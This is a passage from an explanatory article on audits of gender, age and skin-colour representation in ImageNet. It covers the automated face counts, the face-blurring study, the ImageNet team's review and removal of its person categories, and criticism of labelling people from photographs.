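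The validation figures are also in doubt. InsightFace found 3,392 faces in those images and labelled 645 as women and 2,307 as men, so women made up 22% of the labelled faces. The paper does not explain what happened to the other 440. If all were women, the share would be 32%.

### How far the models agree on each category

Prabhu and Birhane also compared the two models category by category. For each of the 1,000 categories, they used each model's output to calculate the number of faces per image, a score for gender skew and an average age, then correlated the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means that the two models' figures fall exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

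| Measure | Correlation between the models | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Faces per image | 0.97 | 95% |
| Gender skew | 0.72 | 52% |
| Average age | 0.57 | 32% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. When one model's estimates show unusually old people in a category, the other model's estimates often do not.

The gender score is the statistical skewness of the labels in a category. The calculation subtracts the category's average from each face's gender label (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), divides by the standard deviation, cubes the result and averages over the faces. Eight men and two women give −1.5, five of each give 0, and two men and eight women give +1.5. However, the printed formula divides by the number of all images in the category, including those without a face. If the calculation followed it, a category with few faces would score close to zero however uneven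 it was, and the models would seem to agree more than they do. For age, the same formula would give a swimwear category an average well below 25, because many of its pictures show no face. The paper lists averages of about 25 to 27 for such categories, so the calculation probably did not follow the formula exactly.

Some of the disagreement comes from categories with only a handful of faces. When the two detectors find different faces in one of these categories, the averages can differ a lot even if both models label every face correctly.

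For automated audits, then, a model's output is a good guide to which categories contain people, a fair guide to which of them lean male or female, and a poor guide to age. A correlation between two models' estimates also cannot verify the overall share of women. Suppose one model estimates the share of women in three categories at 20%, 40% and 60%, and another estimates it at 10%, 20% and 30%. The correlation is 1, even though the second model's estimates are half as large. Agreement also doesn't show that the models are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

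Prabhu and Birhane conclude that models that do well on familiar test sets become unreliable on a new collection of photographs. They consider judging gender from appearance scientifically flawed, and they acknowledge the paradox of having done so for their audit.

The age models can miss children. On test faces, DEX's estimates for children under 15 were off by 8.8 years on average. Prabhu and Birhane list 30 categories in which they found infants or children, including cradle, crib, bib and seat belt. They point out that European data protection law gives special protection to children's personal data.

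Both models estimated that the women in the challenge set were younger than the men. InsightFace put the average age at 26 for women and 33 for men. DEX estimated that 57% of the women were between 15 and 29, compared with 46% of the men.

### Dog breeds and musical instruments

Prabhu and Birhane then asked whether the incidental people in the pictures followed known stereotypes. They used the DEX labels for this, so their results do not independently confirm the 2019 count.

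Prabhu and Birhane sorted the 120 dog breeds into the American Kennel Club's seven groups, such as toy, terrier and working. Earlier research had linked the perceived manliness of a breed to the gender of its owners. The working, herding and non-sporting groups, which they describe as the ones people see as masculine, did lean more towards men. The non-sporting group is an odd fit because it contains poodles as well as bulldogs. Prabhu and Birhane compared the groups using a chart of category averages and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

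Among 17 categories of musical instrument, the harp, cello, oboe, flute and violin had the highest proportions of women, and the drum, banjo, trombone, trumpet and saxophone had the highest proportions of men. DEX labelled 89% of the faces in the saxophone category male. Earlier studies had found a similar division in Western countries in people's ideas about which instruments suit boys and which suit girls.

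These patterns could come from real differences in who plays each instrument or owns each breed, from the search engines, or from both. If, hypothetically, 85% of saxophonists were men, the pictures would overstate their share by only four percentage points. Prabhu and Birhane compare the pictures with stereotypes but not with the real differences, so they cannot tell whether ImageNet exaggerates them.

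### What the volunteers found

Prabhu and Birhane also examined how the photographs show women. They used a model that detects sexual content to narrow the search to about 7,000 pictures, mainly from clothing categories with a high share of young women. Five volunteers checked these by hand and unanimously identified 61, mostly of women, as sexualised or apparently taken without the subject's consent.

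The true number is probably higher, since the volunteers had to agree unanimously and did not check most of the dataset. Prabhu and Birhane also found that they could easily identify some of the people with a commercial face search engine. Adding more pictures like these 61 would raise the share of women in the challenge set, but few people would consider that better representation.

The paper's most visible effect was on another dataset, Tiny Images, an older collection of 80 million thumbnails that also took its nouns from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its category names. After the news site The Register alerted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the university withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies, as The Next Web (2020) reported. MIT blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns and said the collection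 was too large, and the pictures too small, to check by eye. Science Foundation Ireland, a funder of the research, credited Birhane's study with the withdrawal in a press release, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020).

The challenge set stayed online, and its makers decided to hide the faces in it. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested hiding faces, among other remedies, and they complained when the first version of the makers' paper did not cite them. According to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*, Olga Russakovsky promised to add the citation, and the published paper includes it.

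### Finding every face

To blur every face, the makers first had to find every face, and so they produced a much fuller count. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, searched the training, validation and test images in two steps:

1. The face detector, Amazon Rekognition, drew a box around every face it found. This took less than a day and cost under $1,500.
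2. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at the images, 50 at a time, and corrected the boxes. They could move a box, delete it or draw one around a face that the detector had missed.

Three of the 50 images in each batch were tests with deliberately wrong boxes. A worker who failed to correct two of these had to start the batch again.

Yang and colleagues checked the result on 20 categories where they expected the detector to do badly. Ten were mammals, whose faces it might detect as human, and ten had crowds of people. Two graduate students inspected 50 images from each category. The table shows some of the worst cases.

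| Category | False faces, detector | False faces, after workers | Missed faces, detector | Missed faces, after workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 32 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bernese mountain dog | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Irish setter | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Volleyball | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Balance beam | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Maypole | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| All 20 categories | 110 | 25 | 43 | 19 |

The workers removed 77% of the false faces but found only 56% of the missing ones. A box around a gorilla is easier to notice than a face without a box in a crowd of spectators. The final count is therefore probably somewhat low for crowd scenes, especially since Rekognition returns at most 100 faces per image. The overall error rate should be much lower than in these 20 categories, which the team picked because they were hard.

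These errors also cast doubt on the pattern that Prabhu and Birhane found among dog breeds. If the 2019 face detector made similar mistakes, some of the "people" in those categories were dogs that the gender model labelled as male or female. A model trained on photographs of actors might well label a long-haired spaniel female and a heavy-jawed working dog male, which would produce the stereotype even if no owners were in the pictures. The 2019 detector, FaceBoxes, is a different one with a strict cut-off, so this may have happened rarely, but confirming that would require looking at the boxes. The pattern among musical instruments is more reliable because instruments have no faces to be mistaken for human ones.

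Yang and colleagues brought in workers partly because face detectors may do worse on some demographic groups, which would leave those groups with less privacy. The researchers did not break down the remaining errors by gender, age or skin tone, so it is unknown how much the workers reduced any such gap.

### Three counts compared

The workers and the detector together found far more faces than either earlier audit.

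| Count | Images searched | Images with a face | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceBoxes and DEX, 2019 | 1,281,167 | about 105,000 (8.2%) | 132,201 |
| InsightFace, 2020 | 1,331,167 | 83,436 (6.3%) | 101,070 |
| Rekognition and workers, 2021 | 1,431,093 | 243,198 (17.0%) | 562,626 |

Prabhu and Birhane put the prevalence of people at 7.6% to 10.3%. Both figures are the number of faces divided by the number of images, not the share of images that contain a person. They detected faces in 6.3% of the images.

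The three audits searched different numbers of images, so their totals are not directly comparable. If faces are equally common in the training, validation and test images, the training images contain about 504,000 of the 562,626 faces. On that assumption, the 2019 audit covered at most 26% of the faces in the images it searched, and InsightFace covered at most 19%. Any animals among their detections would lower both figures.

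The first audits therefore labelled the gender and age of only a non-random minority of the people in the challenge set. They averaged about 1.2 faces per image with a face, while the 2021 count averaged 2.3, so they must have missed many people in groups and crowds. The missed faces outnumber the counted ones by almost three to one, so they largely determine the overall share of women. If women are 41.6% of the faces in the 2019 count but only 35% of those it missed (an invented figure), they are about 37% of all faces.

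How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. A spectator whose face covers a few pixels is still a person in the dataset with a claim to privacy, but probably has little effect on what a model learns about volleyball. An auditor studying the effect on models could reasonably give more weight to large faces, as the first audits did by accident.

The new count also shows that faces are concentrated in certain categories. They appear in 59% of the images in clothing categories, 48% in musical instrument categories and 35% in wheeled vehicle categories, but in fewer than 2% of the images of birds or insects. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half of the images contain a face. The share ranges from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a fish. The demographic make-up of the challenge set therefore depends heavily on a few kinds of object, especially clothing.

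### What blurring does to accuracy

Yang and colleagues blurred each face and softened the edge of the blur. They trained 15 neural networks on the original images and again on the blurred ones, three times each, and tested each network on the kind of images it had trained on. On average, blurring lowered the share of images for which a network's first guess was right from 70.0% to 69.4%, and the share for which one of its top five guesses was right from 89.1% to 88.6%. Covering the faces with a grey rectangle lowered accuracy slightly more.

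The losses were larger for objects that people hold or wear close to the face. With five guesses, accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. First-guess accuracy also fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, but this had little to do with faces, since most pictures of either breed show no human face. The two breeds look so alike that which label the networks assign is almost arbitrary, and retraining changed which label they assigned more often.

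The networks trained on blurred images also adapted about as well to other tasks. One of these was recognising facial attributes, such as a smile, although results varied between networks.

Blurring therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and researchers use the blurred version. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025), for example, trained image generators on it to avoid exposing people's identities. *Privacy Blur* (2025) compared blurring with other treatments on ImageNet and found that coarse pixelation, with or without added noise, could be a good alternative.

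### What blurring does to later audits

An auditor who has only the blurred images can no longer estimate age or gender from faces. Running a face detector on them would give misleading results, because it would tend to detect the faces that the blurring missed, and these might come disproportionately from particular groups.

Blurring faces would not remove the imbalances. An angler with a blurred face, holding a tench, still has the same build, clothes and hair. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) hid people in two other collections, COCO and OpenImages, and trained a model to predict their gender from what was left. With a rectangle over the whole person in OpenImages, the model scored 63.1% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, so the background alone contained some information about gender.

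Models trained on the blurred ImageNet still learn about faces. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) counted the units in neural networks that respond mainly to human faces. It found 213 in networks trained on the ordinary images and 142, a third fewer, in networks trained on the blurred ones.

Something similar happened with CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images whose makers relied on a detector alone to find the faces to blur. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, estimate that the detector missed real faces in at least 100 million images. They also note that models trained on the blurred collection could still classify race and gender much better than chance. The missed faces may be one reason, and clothes, bodies and backgrounds may be others.

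How blurring affects audits of ImageNet depends on whether the original images remain available. In March 2021, ImageNet's makers told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the unblurred challenge set with the blurred one. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found the blurred version on the ImageNet website alongside the earlier versions.

The blurring project makes a new audit easier, as long as the original images are available. The team released the positions of all the faces (ImageNet, 2021), so an auditor can apply them to the unblurred images and skip the step at which the first two audits lost most of the people.

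### A recount with newer models

Nobody appears to have published such a recount in 2025 or 2026, although the tools have improved. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested FairFace, a model that researchers often use to label faces. The model labeled gender correctly for 97% of faces, race for 90% and age group for 73%. Age is still the hardest to label, particularly for children and adolescents.

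*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared FairFace with DeepFace and CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text, on 1,832 computer-generated faces. FairFace and CLIP each labelled gender correctly for more than 99% of the faces, and DeepFace for 93%. Generated faces are much easier to label than a spectator in the tenth row of a volleyball match, because an image generator asked for a woman tends to produce someone who clearly looks like one.

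A recount on this scale is feasible, since *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) automatically labelled the people in a far larger web collection. There are also better ways to handle a labelling model's errors. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes an audit method whose statistical tests account for these errors, so an auditor is less likely to mistake them for an imbalance in the dataset.

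An auditor could estimate the share of women without a model by having people label about 2,400 faces drawn at random from the 562,626 boxes. The estimate would be accurate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Some of the faces would be too small to judge, and the labels would still record perceived gender. But the two models differ by 15 points, so a sample of this size would show which of them, if either, was close.

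## The ImageNet team's review of its own person categories, 2019–2020

ImageNet's makers had human annotators, rather than a model, label the gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of its pictures. These labels provide the only skin-colour figures for ImageNet based on human judgement. The pictures come from the categories for kinds of people (the person subtree), so the labels can't be used to determine how many women appear in the challenge set.

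The labelling was the last stage of a review that Li, Deng and Russakovsky began in September 2018 with Kaiyu Yang and Klint Qinami of Princeton. They summarised the review on the ImageNet website in September 2019, the same month that an art project, ImageNet Roulette, drew attention to the offensive labels. They presented the full paper, *Towards Fairer Datasets*, in January 2020. The team filtered the categories in stages and then labelled pictures from those that remained.

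| Stage | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Rejected as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Rejected as too hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Of these, with at least 100 images | 139 | not reported |

### Labels that could offend

Twelve graduate students did the first round. Each worked through a spreadsheet with the names and glosses of categories, but no pictures, and marked every category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive categories, such as slurs, are insults in themselves. Sensitive ones may cause offence when applied to the wrong person. The instructions gave nationality, religion, politics and sexual orientation as examples, along with unflattering words such as "thief" and "underling". Students had to read each gloss because the same word can have both a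 safe and an unsafe meaning. For example, "lightweight" is safe when it means a wrestler, but not when it means a person of no importance.

The team wanted no mistakes in its list of safe categories, so it told the students to reject any category they were unsure about. They rejected 56% of the categories. The Art Newspaper (2019) puts the number of offensive categories at 438. That leaves 1,155, the majority of those rejected, that were only sensitive, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist".

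The students did not follow the instructions quite consistently. The instructions list "woman" as sensitive because it classifies people by gender, yet "daughter" and "sister" passed. Yang and colleagues do not report how many students judged each category or how often they agreed, so it is hard to say how much the list would change with twelve different people. They acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let website visitors report more categories.

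Because the students judged words and not pictures, a category they rated safe can still contain offensive pictures. Luccioni and Crawford later examined the 158 categories that passed both rounds and found that "model" consists almost entirely of stereotyped pictures of sexualised women, many of them pornographic.

### How "Bahamian" became a costume

The second round dealt with labels for traits that a photograph cannot show. Yang and colleagues give the category "Bahamian" as an example. Most of its pictures show people in traditional costume, which people from the Bahamas wear only on special occasions.

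Two steps in ImageNet's construction favored pictures of people in costume for "Bahamian." Search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures for a word, which in this case show costumes. Workers then had to decide whether each picture showed a Bahamian. They could not tell from a picture of a man in a T-shirt, so they were more likely to agree on pictures of people in costume. Yang adds, in a Princeton press release republished as Technology Networks' *Can We Make Computer Vision Less Biased?*, that workers given a large set of pictures feel pressure to select some and tend to pick the stereotyped ones.

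A hypothetical example shows how strongly the two steps can reinforce each other. Suppose 2% of all photographs of Bahamians show a costume, but 30% of the search results do. Of 1,000 candidate pictures, 300 show a costume and 700 don't. If the workers accept 80% of the costume pictures and 10% of the others, the category ends up with 240 pictures of costumes and 70 of ordinary clothes, so 77% of its pictures show a costume. The figure would be 30% with the search engines' bias alone and 14% with the workers' bias alone.

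"Bahamian" itself was presumably removed in the first round, since the students were told to treat nationalities as sensitive. But the same thing can happen in inoffensive categories, such as "philanthropist" or "epidemiologist".

### Rating how easily a word calls up a picture

To find such categories, the team used imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated the 1,239 safe categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy), and the team averaged the ratings for each category.

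The team used twenty control questions to catch careless workers. Ten were categories that should be rated 5, such as "skier" and "nurse", and ten should be rated 1, such as "agnostic" and "delegate". It discarded all ratings from any worker whose root-mean-square error on these questions was 2 points or more.

The number of ratings varied by category and averaged 8.8. Collection stopped once the three latest ratings all lay within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues intended this rule to gather more ratings for ambiguous categories, but it can gather fewer. If the first two workers give a 1 and a 5, their average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so any three ratings that follow will lie within one standard deviation, and collection will stop at five ratings however much the workers disagree.

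The median score was 2.60, and the team set the cutoff at 4. It kept "rock star" (4.86), "skier" (4.50) and "cashier" (4.20), and excluded "bookworm" (3.77), "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20). With only about nine ratings per category, a gap like the one between "cashier" and "bookworm" could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues had given different figures for this round in a September 2019 post on their website. Workers had rated 2,394 categories, with a median score of 2.36, and 219 categories scored above 4. Subtracting the 438 offensive categories from the 2,832 leaves 2,394, so the post's figures include both safe and sensitive categories, while the paper's figures leave out the sensitive ones. If the scores did not change, at least 61 sensitive categories scored above 4, which means that people find them easy to picture but might not want to be called by them.

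A high score does not guarantee that people could recognise the category in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, presumably because workers thought of their own families, but a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she is someone's sister, and "daughter" applies to every woman. Luccioni and Crawford also found "friend" and "stranger" among the 158 categories. Unfamiliar words could score too low. "Cotter", a Scottish Highland peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used ease of imagining a category only as a proxy for ease of identifying it, and say they chose it because psychologists had well-tested ways to measure it.

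They also tested whether a neural network classifies imageable categories more accurately. They trained a network on 700 images from each of 143 safe categories that had at least 1,000 images, then tested it on another 200 from each. It classified 63.8% of the images correctly in categories with an imageability score of 4 or more, and 53.0% in the others. The correlation between a category's imageability score and the network's accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

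| Category | Imageability | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black belt | 4.4 | 92 |
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | 40 |
| Ancient (a person who lived in ancient times) | 2.5 | 89 |
| Conversational partner | 1.8 | 20.5 |

The network did badly on "bridegroom" mainly because WordNet has two bridegroom synsets, one for a man at his wedding and one for a man who has recently married. Some workers had evidently not read the gloss for "ancient", as many of its pictures show artefacts. The network did well on that category because artefacts are easy to tell apart from living people. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pictures in a category represent it properly. For example, a network that labelled every picture of a Bahamian costume correctly would have learned to recognise costumes rather than Bahamian people.

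### Men and women in search results for occupations

Yang and colleagues then turned to the mix of people within each category. They expected it to be uneven because the pictures came from search engines. For gender, they relied on Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). In July 2013, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each of 96 occupations and had three workers label the gender of the people in each picture. They kept the 45 occupations for which the labeling worked well, dropping "firefighter", for example, because so many of the pictures were dark silhouettes. They then compared the results with official figures on the American workforce.

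They found that women were underrepresented overall. In an occupation where women hold half the jobs, they would make up about 45% of the people in the pictures (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). They also found that the pictures somewhat exaggerated existing differences, so an occupation with mostly men appeared to have even more of them. The two effects add up in male-dominated occupations and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones. One of the largest gaps was for chief executives, of whom women made up 27% in the United States but 11% in the pictures (Langston, 2015).

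Yang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that image searches exaggerate gender ratios, but Kay and colleagues call the exaggeration slight, and the statistical test for it fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The general shortage of women is better established. In *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), Celis and Keswani repeated the searches for all 96 occupations and got similar results.

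Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Online images amplify gender bias*, using 3,495 nouns for kinds of people from WordNet, the same dictionary ImageNet used. They collected the top 100 Google Images results for each noun in August 2020 and had more than 6,000 workers label the faces. For the 685 occupations that they could match to official statistics, their averages work out at 42.5% women in the pictures and 46% in the jobs. They ran these searches about ten years after ImageNet's.

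There is less evidence that ImageNet's workers made the imbalance worse when they voted. Yang and colleagues again rely on Kay and colleagues, who showed people eight pictures for an occupation and asked them to choose the best one for a business presentation. The participants preferred pictures that matched the occupation's usual gender. According to the published model, the odds of someone choosing a given picture of a man were about twice as high for a job that is 90% male as for one that is 10% male. ImageNet's workers, however, had to select every picture that fitted the label. A person can easily prefer a picture of a male builder for a presentation and still agree that a woman in another picture is a builder.

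### How workers labelled the people

The team labelled 100 randomly chosen images from each of the 139 safe and imageable categories that had at least that many. A worker saw an image with the name and gloss of its category, and did two things:

1. Click on everyone who looked like a member of the category, leaving out people who were too small or in the background.
2. Tick the gender, skin colour and age group of the people selected.

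The first step avoids a problem with the automated counts, which include the bride in the total for "bridegroom". The team considered finding the people with a face detector but decided against it because a detector that works better on some groups would have skewed the results.

Workers could mark a person's gender as male, female or unsure. "Unsure" covered both people whose gender was hard to see and people who fit neither of the other two options. The team based its age groups on discrimination law: under 18, 18 to 40, 40 to 65 and over 65.

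Each label applies to a whole image. A picture of ten male gymnasts and one female gymnast gets one "male" label and one "female" label, so it counts as evenly balanced. Dulhanty and Wong counted faces, and would have recorded ten males and one female.

To screen the workers, the team mixed in pictures it had already labelled and scored each worker's answers on each of them. The score is the number of labels that the worker and the team both chose, divided by the number of different labels that either chose. In the paper's example, a picture shows a Black woman and a white girl, so the correct labels are dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who mistakes the girl for an adult ticks dark, light, female and adult, matching four of the five labels and scoring 0.8. The team discarded the work of anyone whose average score was below 0.5.

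This threshold is low. Suppose a control picture shows one dark-skinned adult woman, and a worker ticks light, female and adult. The worker's labels and the control labels include four different labels in total and have two in common, so the score is exactly 0.5. A worker who got the skin colour wrong in every picture of this kind, and everything else right, would have passed.

As a second safeguard, the team kept a label only if at least two workers, and at least half of those who had seen the image, agreed on it. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the images, and four were enough for 97.3%. This rule guards against individual mistakes but not against mistakes that many workers share, such as judging someone in bright sunlight to be lighter-skinned than they are.

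The workers made 109,545 judgements, which the team combined into 43,897 labels: 14,471 for gender, 14,828 for skin colour and 14,598 for age. That is only slightly more than one label of each kind per image, so few images received labels for both genders or for several age groups.

### Why skin colour and not race

Yang and colleagues started from the characteristics that American anti-discrimination law protects: race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, military history and family status. They judged that a picture can show only colour, gender and age. Most disabled or religious people have no visible sign such as a wheelchair or a headscarf, so a count based on pictures would be far too low.

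The team used skin colour as a substitute for race because it is easier to see, but it is a rough substitute. Luccioni and Crawford report that the category "rapper" contains only pictures of Black men, while just 66.4% of its skin labels are "dark". If both are right, about a third of the skin labels for these Black men were "medium" or "light". The labels also cannot be used to tell whether ImageNet has few people of East Asian or Latin American descent, for example, since people in both groups may have light or medium skin.

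The three skin groups derive from the individual typology angle, a measure that dermatologists use. It depends on two properties of a colour, its lightness L\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b\*, which is positive for yellowish colours and negative for bluish ones:

angle = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Skin with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15 has an angle of 45 degrees. With the same b\* and an L\* of 40, the angle is −34 degrees. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* lists the six standard groups.

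| Group | Angle in degrees |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55 |
| Light | 41 to 55 |
| Intermediate | 28 to 41 |
| Tan | 10 to 28 |
| Brown | −30 to 10 |
| Dark | below −30 |

Medical researchers measure this angle with an instrument. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, for example, took four readings with a spectrophotometer held against the back of each patient's hand. Nobody calculated the angle for ImageNet. Its workers estimated skin colour by eye from a photograph, with only a few example pictures for each group and an instruction to try to ignore the lighting to guide them.

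Yang and colleagues combined the six groups into light, medium and dark, but do not say which groups went into each category. If they merged the groups in pairs, "dark" covers everyone below 10 degrees. If "dark" means only the darkest of the six groups, it covers far fewer people, and a low share of dark skin would be less surprising.

### What the labels showed

The workers labelled dark skin in only 6.2% of cases, averaged over the 139 categories. The three highest categories, by a wide margin, were "rapper" (66.4%), "first lady" (51.9%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). Without them, the average for the other 136 would be about 5.2%. Yang and colleagues point out that rappers and basketball players fit a stereotype. The high figure for "first lady" is largely due to one person, Michelle Obama, rather than a stereotype. She appears in most of that category's pictures, and her husband was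 president while the team was building ImageNet.

Women were under-represented overall, although some categories had mostly women. Yang and colleagues show this only in a chart and give no total. The result supports Dulhanty and Wong's finding that women are a minority in the person subtree, and it is based on workers' labels, which do not depend on Dulhanty and Wong's gender model. Few pictures were labelled "unsure" except in "birth" (58.2%), which contains pictures of newborn babies, and "scuba diver" (16.5%), where masks and suits hide the person.

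The paper again shows age only in a chart. According to the press release, adults over 40 were under-represented in most categories, which also agrees with the automated count. The shortage may partly reflect how the web portrays women. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although the American workforce has no systematic age difference between women and men.

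Yang and colleagues do not say what they compare these shares with when they call a group under-represented. For gender, an even split between men and women is a plausible baseline. The baseline for skin colour is harder to guess. The 6.2% share is far below an even three-way split, but how far it is from a population's actual share depends on the country and on where "dark" begins.

The 6.2% figure counts every category equally, whatever its size, so it describes the average category rather than the images as a whole. A sample of 100 images leaves a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points for a single category, though the overall average is much more precise.

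Third, the team labelled only categories that had passed both rounds of filtering. The first round was meant to remove categories for nationality, race and religion, which may well have contained a large share of the dark-skinned people in the subtree. The 6.2% may therefore be too low for the person subtree as it stood before 2019.

### A tool to rebalance the pictures

Yang and colleagues considered collecting more pictures of the missing groups, but doubted that biased search engines would supply them. Instead, they proposed a web tool that makes a category more balanced by leaving pictures out. A user would choose a category, one attribute and a target balance, and receive a set of pictures that matches it.

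Users chose the target. The press release gives the example of "programmer", where about 90% of the people pictured may be men, while about 20% of American programmers are women. A user who wants a realistic set could ask for 80% men and 20% women, and one who wants a model to work equally well for both could ask for an even split. Yang says in the release that the right mix also differs between countries, and that the team did not want to settle the question for everyone.

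The tool had three rules to protect the privacy of the people in the pictures:

- It uses only 90% of the pictures from the smallest group requested.
- A user must request at least two groups, and so cannot ask for women only.
- Each requested group must have at least ten pictures.

Suppose a category has 850 pictures of men and 150 of women, and a user asks for an even split. The tool drops 15 of the pictures of women and returns the other 135 along with 135 pictures of men, so the user receives 270 of the original 1,000 pictures.

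The 90% rule is meant to stop users from working out the gender labels by comparing the balanced set with the full category. In a category with 850 pictures of men and 150 of women, the tool would return 150 of each without the rule, and a user would know that workers had labelled all 700 missing pictures male. With the rule, it returns 135 of each, so 715 pictures of men and 15 of women are missing. A user who assumes that a missing picture was labelled male will still be right 98% of the time. In a category with 550 men and 450 women, the same assumption would be right 76% of the time. The protection is therefore weakest in the most skewed categories, which most need balancing.

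The tool could balance only one attribute at a time, because balancing two would leave too few pictures. If 6.2% of the 150 women in the example have dark skin, only about nine pictures show dark-skinned women, which is below the minimum of ten.

Yang and colleagues estimated that they could offer an even split by gender in 131 of the 139 categories, by skin colour in 117 and by adult age group in 81. These must be projections for the full categories, since ten pictures of dark-skinned people in each of 117 samples of 100 would put their average share above 8%. In the other 58 categories, at least one of the three adult age groups apparently had fewer than ten pictures.

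### Why the team kept the labels private

The labels have never been public. Yang and colleagues argue that a wrong label for gender, skin colour or age can distress the person in the photograph, and that some of the labels are bound to be wrong. The people in the pictures also had not agreed to be in ImageNet or to have strangers publish guesses about their gender.

The team accepts that this limits other researchers. Without labels for each image, they cannot use these pictures to test whether a model makes more mistakes on women than on men, or on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people. They also cannot check the labels, find out how often the workers disagreed about skin colour, count dark-skinned women separately from dark-skinned men, or measure how often Dulhanty and Wong's gender model is wrong on ImageNet's own pictures.

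The argument for secrecy is strong for individual images but much weaker for totals. The paper gives a chart and a handful of percentages, not a table counting each kind of label in each of the 139 categories. Such a table would have revealed almost nothing about any one person, except where everyone in a category got the same label. It would also have allowed others to calculate the overall share of women and compare each category with a baseline of their choice.

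### What happened to the person categories

The team had stopped offering the full ImageNet for download in January 2019, during the review, and left only the challenge set available. In October 2019 it promised a first set of updates by the end of the year. On 11 March 2021 ImageNet announced a new version of the full dataset without the rejected person categories. The challenge set's 1,000 categories did not change; all three of its person categories had passed both rounds.

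Yang and colleagues had planned to delete the unsafe categories and only to advise against training on the ones that were hard to picture, but in the new version the team deleted both. It appears to have deleted 2,674 categories, 1,593 of them unsafe and 1,081 hard to picture, rather than the 2,702 given in the announcement. Hugging Face, a site that hosts a copy, also gives the number of missing categories as 2,674, and this total is consistent with Luccioni and Crawford's count of 19,167 remaining categories, 158 of them for people. The number of images fell from 14,197,087 to 13,153,500, and the difference of 1,043,587 is exactly the number of images in those 2,674 categories.

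Luccioni and Crawford found that 25,593 images from categories deleted from the older version remain in the new one because they had more than one label. Pictures from "songstress" remain under "singer", which is harmless, but some from "cover girl" remain under "G-string".

The rebalancing tool appears never to have been released. The 2020 press release said that ImageNet would soon be available with the tool, but the March 2021 announcement does not mention it. That announcement was still the latest news on ImageNet's home page in mid-2026. Yang and colleagues' project page offers the paper, its citation and a link to the blog post.

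As of August 2026, anyone can get the challenge set from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, according to ImageNet's *Download* page. To get the full dataset, researchers must log in or request access, and agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. The ImageNet website's banner still lists 14,197,122 images and 21,841 synsets, the totals from before the review.

Few developers seem to have switched to the new version. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on some version of full ImageNet, and found only one that used it. The others used the 2011 version, Google's and Microsoft's own copies, or a reduced version from 2021. Twenty of the 65 models were made after the new version was released. The press release states that researchers had rarely used the person categories. This may be true of researchers who wanted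 to recognise particular kinds of people, such as cashiers, but a model trained on the whole 2011 version learns all 2,832 person categories.

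## The objection to sorting people into visual categories

The ImageNet team's rebalancing tool would have given users an even mix of people under each label. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen thought the problem was the labels themselves. In *Excavating AI* (2019), an essay published alongside an exhibition in Milan, they argue that nobody can read a person's character or identity from a photograph, so a better mix of photographs would not correct a dataset that labels people this way. They see "no easy technical 'fix'" in changing the demographics, deleting offensive words or equalising skin tones.

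### A balanced category of debtors

Crawford and Paglen look at three levels of a dataset: the tree of categories, each category, and each labelled picture. In ImageNet's tree, "hermaphrodite" came under "bisexual", which came under "sensualist". The categories included "debtor" and "snob", and there were separate ones for assistant and associate professors, although the two ranks look no different. A picture of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob".

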